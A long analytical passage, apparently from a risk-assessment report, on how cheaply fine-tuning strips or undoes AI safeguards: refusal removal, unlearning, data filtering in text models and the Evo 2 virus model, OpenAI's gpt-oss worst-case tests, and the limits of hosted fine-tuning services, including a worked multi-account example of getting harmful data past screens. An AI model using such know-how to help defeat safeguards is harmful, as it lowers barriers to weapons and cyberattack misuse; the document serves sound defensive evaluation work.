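The safeguard failed without any further training when the prompt contained the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking kept the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

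How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs the model for. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That seems right when the answer is in the paper's abstract, but less convincing for a long project where the model might have to combine dozens of papers and notice which one applies. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They say the same may be true of models, but know of no direct test on large ones.

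Filtering has done worse in biological models. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, and its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on a group of related human viruses but held back one species, then tested how well the model predicted that species' sequences. Within 50 steps, it predicted them as well as it predicted the harmless DNA in its original training data. This took 0.72 GPU-hours on an H100, or about $2.

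The gain did not extend far beyond close relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the grouping above species, 1,000 steps reduced the model's prediction error by only about 20 percent in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. Wei and colleagues find the quick recovery within a genus unsurprising because related species have similar sequences. An attacker would therefore need data from close relatives of the target virus, but the researchers found more than 10 million human virus sequences in a public database.

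Predicting a sequence is also much easier than designing a dangerous virus. In a harder test, the model ranked mutations by their predicted effects on viral proteins. After 2,000 steps, or 28.9 GPU-hours, the correlation between its rankings and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. That correlation is still weak, though it approaches that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such filtering. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers extracted comparable predictions from Evo 2's internal activity with a simple statistical model, so some of the knowledge seems to have been in the model despite the filter.

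*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes another test, in which fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses partly restored Evo 2's concerning abilities. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than stopping them, and notes that such fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill.

Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the text models and gave way after 50 in Evo 2, but the tests set different standards. Evo 2 had to predict sequences much like the ones it had just seen, whereas the text models had to answer questions about facts scattered through thousands of papers. An assessor should not apply a durability figure from one kind of model or test to another.

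### Improving a skill

Hacking is one of the cheapest skills to improve, because a computer can grade the attempts. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a Princeton study of AI agents on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. With 8 H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised an agent's success rate to more than 40 percent above its starting level.

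Only one of the study's five methods, self-training, changes the weights. It fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts, so nobody has to write examples. The other methods were repeating each task, allowing more actions per attempt, rewriting the prompt after failures and reorganising how the agent plans and uses its tools. Rewriting the prompt showed the greatest potential. A budget that covers only fine-tuning would therefore leave out most of what an attacker could do with the same $36, including methods that work without access to the weights.

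Repeating a task works best if a failed attempt leaves no trace, but a real target may lock an account or alert its owner after the first few failures. Wei reports that the potential gains differ considerably between environments where earlier actions persist and those where they do not. The result also concerns a skill the agent already had to some extent. It shows that practice with automatic grading takes little effort, but gives little idea of how much effort it would take to teach a model something it cannot do at all.

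### Using these results in a budget

The table compares the main attacks. Dollar figures assume $3 per GPU-hour, except for the hacking study, which gave its own.

| Source | Model and safeguard | Size of attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 70 billion weights, trained to refuse | 64 examples, 30 trial settings | Harmfulness of 0.93 out of 1 |
| Che and colleagues | 8 billion weights, eight unlearning methods | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples | More than 30 points restored for all usable models |
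| Qi and colleagues | 8 billion weights, TAR | 1,000 steps, five runs per attack | More than 60 percent on WMDP-Bio |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, filtered text | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens, 34 GPU-hours (about $100) | Resisted, unless the prompt supplied the text |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights, filtered sequences | 50 steps, 0.72 GPU-hours (about $2) | Recovered for closely related species |
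| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, as above | 2,000 steps, 28.9 GPU-hours (about $87) | Mutation ranking partly recovered |
| Wei | Hacking agent | 8 GPU-hours (under $36) | Success rate up by more than 40 percent |

O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 10,000 steps with batches of 16 passages, so the model processed about 160,000 passages. That is more than 1,000 times the 128 examples that undid the unlearning methods, and the attack still failed. The amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs to recover the same knowledge could therefore differ a thousandfold, depending on whether the developer suppressed it through unlearning or filtered it out of the training data.

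O'Brien and colleagues' result, like that of any failed attack, does not set a lower bound on the break-even budget. Qi and colleagues suggest a more careful way to state such results, modeled on the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent statement for a filtered model would specify the training data, methods, number of runs and compute used in the attack, and would not cover other attacks.

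Fine-tuning tests may cover some attacks that nobody tried. On 64 of 65 models in Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks. But *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* treats resistance to fine-tuning alone as an incomplete standard, on the grounds that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources and without any training.

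Almost all these models are far smaller than the ones that worry governments. If computation per token grows in proportion to the number of weights, O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, would take about 4,900 GPU-hours and cost about $15,000. This would fit the illustrative compute budget of a skilled developer, although a single server would not have enough memory for conventional full fine-tuning. The number of steps might also change with model size, but the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how size affects the durability of different safeguards. That relationship matters more than the compute per step, because a safeguard that took a hundred times as many steps to undo in a larger model could put the attack out of reach for all but well-resourced actors.

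The largest gap is that none of these experiments measured the cost of teaching a model a skill that it lacks and that no computer can grade. The seven-figure compute budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss is at least 25,000 times what the Princeton team spent on its hacking agent.

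## What budget did OpenAI assume for gpt-oss, and what did its tests find?

OpenAI has published the fullest account of a developer trying to teach a large model dangerous skills before releasing its weights. Its researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights. According to *can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from the European think tank CFG, OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues published their results on 5 August 2025, and these contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

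The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracked, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold for that risk and they doubted that some extra fine-tuning would change this.

### The adversary OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect training data in the harmful field and has a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars), but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

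The table compares these assumptions with what the testers themselves had, using the six components of a budget.

| Component | Assumed attacker | OpenAI's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Can collect data in the harmful field; no amount given | Public, internal and synthetic biology data; 264 hacking exercises |
| Compute | Seven figures in dollars, as an example | Not reported |
| Expertise | Strong in machine learning | OpenAI researchers, with some data built by biology specialists |
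| Access | Downloaded weights | A near-final version of the model |
| Time | Not stated | Not reported |
| Attempts | Not stated | 12 tries per hacking task in the main results |

"Seven figures" could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for two weeks. Just under $10 million would run the same GPUs for more than four months. Wallace and colleagues did not report how much compute they used, so readers can't tell whether the tests came close to either amount.

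In other respects the testers were probably better equipped than the attacker they described. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning and the same software the company uses to train its own reasoning models. They also had o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to help write training data. Few outsiders could have matched these resources in 2025, even with a large budget for GPUs.

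Such a capable attacker is relevant even though OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives to novices, because novices could download a model that a skilled team had trained. Wallace and colleagues also say that using data beyond a novice's reach helps them estimate an upper bound on how much a novice could gain.

### Removing the refusals

The researchers first gave gpt-oss an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. After light tuning of the settings, the model refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

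Reinforcement learning is a laborious way to remove a model's refusals, and attackers have achieved similar results without OpenAI's resources. CFG reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, with the safeguards removed, have appeared since the release. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These figures support the earlier assumption that every user has a copy without refusals.

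### Training for biology

For biology, the researchers ran further reinforcement learning in which the model could search the web while it reasoned. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, but the team trained it to browse better because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised earlier models' scores on biological risk tests.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on public and internal sets of biology and chemistry questions, including an internal set on practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI had built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They added the data from the anti-refusal stage and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its research agent. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss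 to find them.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning any of them. OpenAI's four internal tests gave these results:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
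|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that rely on experience or contacts in the field | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in 52 protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Significantly better |

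Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on Gryphon Free Response from zero to above the expert baseline, but this test mostly measures whether the model will answer. Protocol debugging is a better test of whether the training added skill, and the model still scored below the experts on it, even though it was trained on data aimed at that weakness.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Some of these tests are small. The virology test had only 101 questions after the team removed those with images, so its standard error is up to 5 points. The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is even weaker evidence of a real difference, since Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide.

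OpenAI also tried using more compute on each question by having many copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the biology scores.

### Training for hacking

The researchers then trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with standard security-testing tools and could browse the web. To prevent cheating, the researchers blocked sites with solutions and pages that named the exercise or contained the hidden text. They held back the professional-level exercises for the final test.

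The training raised the score on professional exercises slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty, and the score stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them rated easy, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. They expected that a security professional could solve all five. No model they tested, including o3, solved any of them without hints.

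OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, first as written and then with gpt-oss rewording each step. In another method, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best. None of these methods gained more than four percentage points.

That left repetition. The team fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of tries and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75 percent of the professional exercises. If k is the number of tries, the formula for the percentage solved is

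pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k^α</sup>),

where p is the chance of success on one try and α allows for tries that fail for the same reason. When α is 1, the tries are independent. A lower α makes each extra try worth less. For the earlier example of a 3 percent success rate and 100 tries, the formula gives the same 95 percent if α is 1. If α is 0.5, the 100 tries count for only 10 and the result is 26 percent.

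The researchers call this estimate naive. They chose a formula that approaches 100 percent as the number of tries increases, which assumes that the model would eventually solve every task. If the model can't solve some of them, 367 tries is too low, and it might not reach 75 percent with any number of tries.

Even if the figure is right, what it implies about risk depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone searching open-source code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts on their own machines without being noticed, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before the 367th attempt.

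### Why the budget bought more in biology

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. The fine-tuned model had a browser but did not try to use it in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time.

The model's general weakness at long tasks limited its hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work before the malicious fine-tuning began, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a little more training, on hacking alone, made hardly any difference.

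Earlier experiments removed refusals for a few hundred dollars or less, and anyone who downloads gpt-oss can connect it to a browser, so much of the improvement in biology may be available to a skilled developer with one server. S(B) probably rises steeply at small budgets and then much more slowly. If the High threshold had fallen on the steep part, the break-even budget would have been far below $1 million, and a report that mentioned only an attacker with a seven-figure budget would have overstated how much money an attacker needed.

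The researchers could have checked this by reporting scores at several levels of spending. They show Gryphon Free Response scores rising during training, but they plot them only against the number of steps and don't report the compute used. Plotting scores against GPU-hours would let readers use the same tests to assess an attacker with a smaller budget.

The hacking result seems to conflict with the Princeton study, in which an agent improved a great deal with only 8 GPU-hours. But that agent may have had more room to improve, and the study's most promising method involved no training. The two results suggest that how much a given budget improves a model's hacking depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer has already trained the model to work as an agent.

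The hacking results are also weak evidence about current models. In 2025 the best models struggled to carry out a complex attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). An open-weight model with comparable general ability would not have the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. Specialised training might then add more capability, or the model might cross a threshold without it.

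### What the tests left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capabilities, so an attacker with the assumed budget might have got further than they did.

One is the size and range of the training data. The hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. There were also only 264 of them, which is a small number for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes training a later open-weight model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Few attackers could assemble that many hacking exercises, but an attacker with millions of dollars could surely find or generate more than 264. This shortage might partly explain the lack of progress in hacking.

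The model's tools were also basic, little more than a browser or a terminal. Other researchers had already improved results by having one agent plan the work and delegate parts of it to other agents, and Wallace and colleagues say that specialised security software or a combination of several models might also have helped. Building such a system takes engineering time more than GPUs, so a budget stated in dollars of compute can easily leave that time out.

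The most important omission is that the testers did not restore the data OpenAI had removed from gpt-oss's pretraining. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The testers relied on reinforcement learning, which is better at improving how a model uses information it has already learned than at adding new facts. They acknowledge that more pretraining on the filtered documents might have produced further gains.

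OpenAI did look for signs that reducing the biology text in gpt-oss's training data mattered. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After anti-refusal training, the two models had similar biology scores. The researchers infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

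The comparison supports that inference less strongly than it appears to, because it shows the effect of halving some biology data rather than removing the most hazardous documents altogether. The models may also differ in other ways that affect their scores. Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case where filtering did not work, in contrast to O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, and suggest that the details of the filtering matter. They add that developers seldom publish enough about their filters to allow a precise comparison.

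Training gpt-oss on the removed text would have fitted easily within the assumed budget. O'Brien and colleagues spent 34 GPU-hours training a smaller model on biology papers. If compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same training would take about 590 GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b and cost about $1,800. Training on ten times as much text would cost about $18,000, so $1 million would pay for more than 50 such runs. The true cost is probably lower, because gpt-oss uses only some of its weights for each token.

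An attacker would first have to find the right documents, whereas a developer that has filtered its own data can in principle recover what it removed. The developer is therefore unusually well placed to run this test, which would also show how much protection the filter gives.

The team also relied mainly on reinforcement learning to modify the model. Casper and colleagues list other ways to change a model, including merging it with another, pruning some of its weights and editing it directly. Nobody knows which of these matter most for a worst-case estimate.

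### Could gpt-oss have met the threshold anyway?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was not convinced that OpenAI's tests ruled this out. Soon after the release, he said there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that gpt-oss would turn out to have met OpenAI's High threshold for biological and similar weapons. He guessed 35 percent for o3.

The estimate for o3 may matter more for OpenAI's argument. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. If that judgement was wrong, a score below o3's provides little reassurance. OpenAI's models were also close to the High threshold by its own account, since it had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology.

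Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job given low or moderate effort, meaning that the team had not done much research into how to get the most out of a model in biology. He also doubted that the filtering worked well, because he would have expected a good filter to reduce the model's virology scores sharply and saw no sign of such a drop.

He still tentatively supported releasing the weights, and agreed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models at helping with biological weapons. By his rough estimate, the release might cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but would save more lives than that in the longer run, partly because safety researchers could use the model.

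These are Greenblatt's guesses, and he did not publish a calculation behind them. Some people who replied to him thought the model was less dangerous than its scores implied. One argued that gpt-oss did much worse on private or unusual tests than on well-known ones, and invented facts so often that it posed almost no risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, said that written tests don't measure skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. A model with high scores might therefore still be of little use to a novice.

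This disagreement is about the threshold as much as the model, so more compute for fine-tuning would not settle it. The threshold concerns real help to a novice, while most of OpenAI's tests are harmless proxies for steps toward a weapon. An assessor could spend the full seven-figure budget, measure every score precisely and still not know what score counts as High. A trial comparing novices' laboratory work with and without the fine-tuned model would address the question more directly, but it would be slow and expensive.

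Even a 25 percent chance matters, because nobody can undo the release. It is a reason to doubt OpenAI's verdict of "below High", but a weaker objection to the other claim OpenAI relied on, that the release added little to what other open-weight models already offered.

### Which developers have done this since?

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier case besides gpt-oss. At least one other developer has since reported such tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version two weeks later. The company says its safety work on both included a fine-tuning study to draw out their worst-case capabilities.

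Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes testing "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the same description for the smaller model. The company concluded that neither release would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

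The company does not state a budget for data or compute in either card, describe the assumed attacker or explain how it suppressed the refusals. The phrase "refusal-suppressed" suggests something close to OpenAI's anti-refusal stage, but it is unclear whether the company also trained the models to be better at biology or hacking.

Casper and colleagues' statement may still hold despite Inkling's release, depending on what counts as frontier. Inkling is far larger than gpt-oss, with 975 billion weights, but Thinking Machines Lab says it is not among the most capable models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Inkling scored 29.7 percent without tools, while GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 40.1 percent. A fine-tuning test would be most informative for the strongest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models gain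 more in dangerous capability when someone strips their safeguards, so developers can't assume that OpenAI's result for a 120-billion-weight model applies to one several times the size.

Published testing practice has not kept up with expectations. Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. But their account of Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 mentions safety evaluations by vetted partners without saying whether any involved fine-tuning.

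It also remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when attackers can realistically tamper with it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has a field for the effort required to bypass a model's safety measures. If developers used it to report the data, compute and expertise they had tested, readers could compare releases.

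Thinking Machines Lab was more cautious with its next model, Inkling 2 Small. It introduced the model on 5 November 2026 but kept the weights closed until outside testers had finished their work, and planned to publish them the following week. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model through Tinker, the company's own service.

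## How far do the limits of a hosted fine-tuning service lower the budget to assume?

An attacker who can reach a model only through a service such as Tinker can use only the training procedures the service offers, on data the provider accepts, while the account stays open. If the attacker could have done the training alone, these limits shrink the set of possible procedures, F(B), so S(B) falls or stays the same. An assessor may therefore assume a smaller budget, but only to the extent that the limits hold against someone trying to get around them.

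### What each restriction cuts

| Restriction | Part of the budget it cuts | What it leaves the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on data and training length | Data and compute | More jobs, or more accounts |
| Adapters only | Compute, and the choice of procedures | Anything a small add-on like LoRA can do |
| Fixed training methods | The choice of procedures | The methods on offer, with the engineering done |
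| Screening of uploaded data | Data | Data the screen does not recognise as harmful |
| Tests of the tuned model | Attempts, since a failed run is wasted | Changes the tests do not measure |
| Identity checks | Access, and the number of accounts | Real affiliations, or other people's identities |
| Logging | Time before discovery | The time until someone acts on the logs |
| No export of weights | Access, and the chance to publish a derivative | The model's answers |
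| Revocation | Time | Whatever the attacker has already saved |

The published caps on data are high. For its Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud accepts a training file of up to 1 gigabyte, with at most 10 million text examples. At roughly four bytes per token, a 1-gigabyte file holds about 250 million tokens, not far below the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. Google's quota on jobs limits only how many a customer runs at once. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job can start from a model the customer has already tuned, so a cap on each job would not limit the total amount of training.

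AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a limit of 20,000 prompts for Amazon's own models. OpenAI had 264 hacking exercises when it tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous, so an attacker would probably run out of good tasks long before reaching Amazon's cap. The cap looks like an engineering limit rather than a safety measure. A cap low enough to prevent misuse would also block much ordinary business use.

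Restricting customers to adapters does little to protect a model's refusals, since plain LoRA training did almost as much damage as the worst attack in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The restriction may do more to hinder an attacker who wants to add a large body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it does, because their filtered models withstood both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

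A service's fixed training methods stop an attacker from inventing a new procedure, but they also make up for expertise the attacker might lack. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the tasks and a way to grade them, and the provider does the rest. Hacking is especially well suited to automatic grading, and AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes two kinds of grader, the customer's own code and another AI model.

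Tinker leaves customers the most freedom. eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* describes a service that lets customers experiment with their own algorithms and data without having to manage training across many machines. In its *Tinker* announcement, Thinking Machines Lab opened the service to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. A person who owns no GPUs can now train an adapter for that model. Hosting can therefore raise the budget to assume for weaker attackers.

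### Screening and testing

On its Azure cloud, Microsoft checks uploaded training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which categories failed and doesn't charge for the job, so a rejected attempt costs an attacker little money and gives them some information. The main drawback for the attacker is that the attempt leaves a record.

Screening also blocks harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini as unsafe, although its own moderation model had flagged none of the entries and it had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. This is one customer's account, but if such mistakes are common, a provider will be under pressure to loosen its screening.

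Dual-use training data is harder to screen than a request for a bomb, because a set of corrected virology protocols looks like ordinary science and usually is. The service's screen is therefore likely to catch crude anti-refusal data more often than the data an attacker would need to teach a model a new biological skill.

Tests of the finished model have a similar gap. OpenAI scores each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and "illicit" advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. These tests measure the model's willingness to produce content OpenAI forbids, not its skill. A model that still refused openly criminal requests but had become much better at fixing failed experiments could pass all 13.

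### Identity, logging and control of the weights

An identity check adds more difficulty to opening a second account than to opening the first. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, when OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, it admitted only verified organisations, while any paying customer could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano. Requiring verification hinders Zhang's criminal group more than the radicalised researcher, who has a genuine university affiliation.

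Logging helps only if the provider can tell customers apart and someone reads the logs. A company that resells access may have thousands of users behind one account. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced labels in November 2026 that let resellers attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the whole project. The labels are optional, and a reseller set up by an attacker is unlikely to use them honestly.

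Keeping the weights on the provider's servers may be the most valuable restriction, because it stops one skilled group from modifying a model that everyone else can then download. A customer can still collect a tuned model's answers and train another model on them, as developers openly do. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. But an attacker who copies a skill this way has to pay for a second round of training and may lose some of the skill.

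A provider can cut short an attacker's use of a tuned model by closing the account. How much that matters depends on the crime. Someone running a long hacking campaign loses the tool, but someone who needed 50 good answers about a pathogen may already have them.

### Which models can customers retrain in late 2026?

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it announced that organisations that had never used the service could no longer start, and that existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service covers GPT-4.1 and other models from 2025 or earlier, but not the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions on 14 January 2027, so a version tuned in the first days of that year will last less than two weeks. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations*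 page listed for shutdown in October 2026.

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Its release notes for October and November 2026 list supervised fine-tuning for several small, fast models, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Gemini 3.8 Flash. They list no tuning for the Gemini 4 models, which Google added to the same platform in those months. In September, Google Cloud also added a console preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models, in which customers write their own reward functions.

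Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from many developers but lets customers fine-tune only some of them. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists recent Claude models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The other models on that page are Amazon's own and several versions of Meta's Llama 3. For reinforcement fine-tuning, Amazon offers its Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B.

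The developers of the strongest closed models sell access to them but mostly let the public fine-tune only older or smaller ones. This restriction limits attackers more than any cap or screen does. If no outsider can fine-tune a model, the budget for hosted attacks is zero, but an assessor should ask whether the developer has private fine-tuning arrangements with selected customers.

A hosted service's limits do very little to lower the budget to assume for open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's full weights on the day it opened the model for tuning on Tinker, so an attacker who dislikes Tinker's rules can download the model and train it elsewhere. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers modified copies as well as the original weights, which lets the company object to misuse on legal grounds but not prevent it. The assessor should therefore assume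 the budget of an attacker who has the full weights, and add whatever the service contributes to people without their own hardware.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider allows each account to train on 50 million tokens, an attacker controls five accounts, and 20 percent of harmful data gets past the screen. If n is the number of accounts, c the cap and q the share that passes, the usable harmful data is

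n × c × q = 5 × 50 million × 0.2 = 50 million tokens.

This assumes that rejected data counts toward the cap. If it doesn't, the attacker can keep submitting data until all five accounts reach the cap, and the total rises to 250 million tokens. The screen would then slow the attacker down, and the attacker might lose the accounts, but it wouldn't reduce the total amount of training data. An attacker who works out which kinds of data pass can also raise q.

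Fifty million tokens is about a sixth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their failed attempt to restore filtered knowledge, but it is far more than an attacker needs to remove refusals. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 harmful examples, or 32,000 tokens at 500 tokens each, to make Llama-3-70B-Instruct comply with almost anything. To let through less than that from the attacker's five accounts, the screen would have to catch about 99.987 percent of the harmful data. Caps and screens with plausible error rates can restrict large training projects, but they can't be relied on to stop an attacker from removing refusals.

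The formula also leaves out detection. Suppose the provider has a 30 percent chance of catching each account before it finishes, independently of the others. On average, 3.5 of the five accounts will survive, which reduces the usable data to 35 million tokens. If the provider can link the accounts and closes all of them when it catches one, the attacker has only a 17 percent chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of completing the plan. In that case, each extra account adds capacity but also raises the chance of losing every account. Knowing how well the provider links accounts is therefore as important to an assessor as knowing how many tokens it allows.

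Outsiders will find q the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but the provider can measure it by running its own harmful test data through the screen. A provider that wants credit for screening in a risk assessment should have to report the result.

### How well have the restrictions held?

The limits of hosted services did little to stop early attacks. Stanford HAI (2024) reports in a policy brief that the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 used ten harmful examples and cost only $0.20. It also reports that small datasets weakened the model's safeguards without being flagged by moderation tools. OpenAI still requires at least ten examples in a training file, so even the smallest job it accepts has as many examples as that attack used.

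Providers have since added or tightened checks, and GPT-3.5 is no longer available, so these results do not give a current success rate. But they do show that an attack on refusals can be too small for any practical cap to stop. Davies, Winsor and colleagues later concluded in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that screening samples one by one has basic limits, because samples that each look harmless can do damage together. A better classifier would not remove that problem, though monitoring an account's whole pattern of activity might reduce it.

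Tse and colleagues, who stress the advantages of hosted control, also acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override a model's safeguards. An assessor should therefore assume, on this evidence, that a determined customer can remove refusals from any model the provider lets the public fine-tune, unless a serious attempt to remove them has failed.

There is much less evidence on attacks that teach a model new skills. An attacker would need more data, runs and time, which would give the provider more chances to notice. Hosted limits probably raise the break-even budget for such attacks, but the early experiments do not show by how much.

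### Testing every form of access

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) required expert testers to attack every deployed form of any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This included any fine-tuning service or released weights. The tests had to show "no practically important catastrophic misuse", and Anthropic expected them to take at least many dozens of hours per topic.

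Anthropic added in the policy that passing the test might be difficult or impossible with released weights or unmoderated fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards so easily. Even for less dangerous models, it wanted any automated fine-tuning service to filter the training data and check the tuned models for lost safeguards.

The rule requires testers to try to defeat a provider's screens and caps as customers would, so the provider can't pass just by listing them. To match a realistic attacker, the testers would need several accounts and enough time to learn from rejections, and they couldn't have inside knowledge of the screen. Passing would still not prove that the limits hold, because another attack might succeed where the testers' attacks failed.

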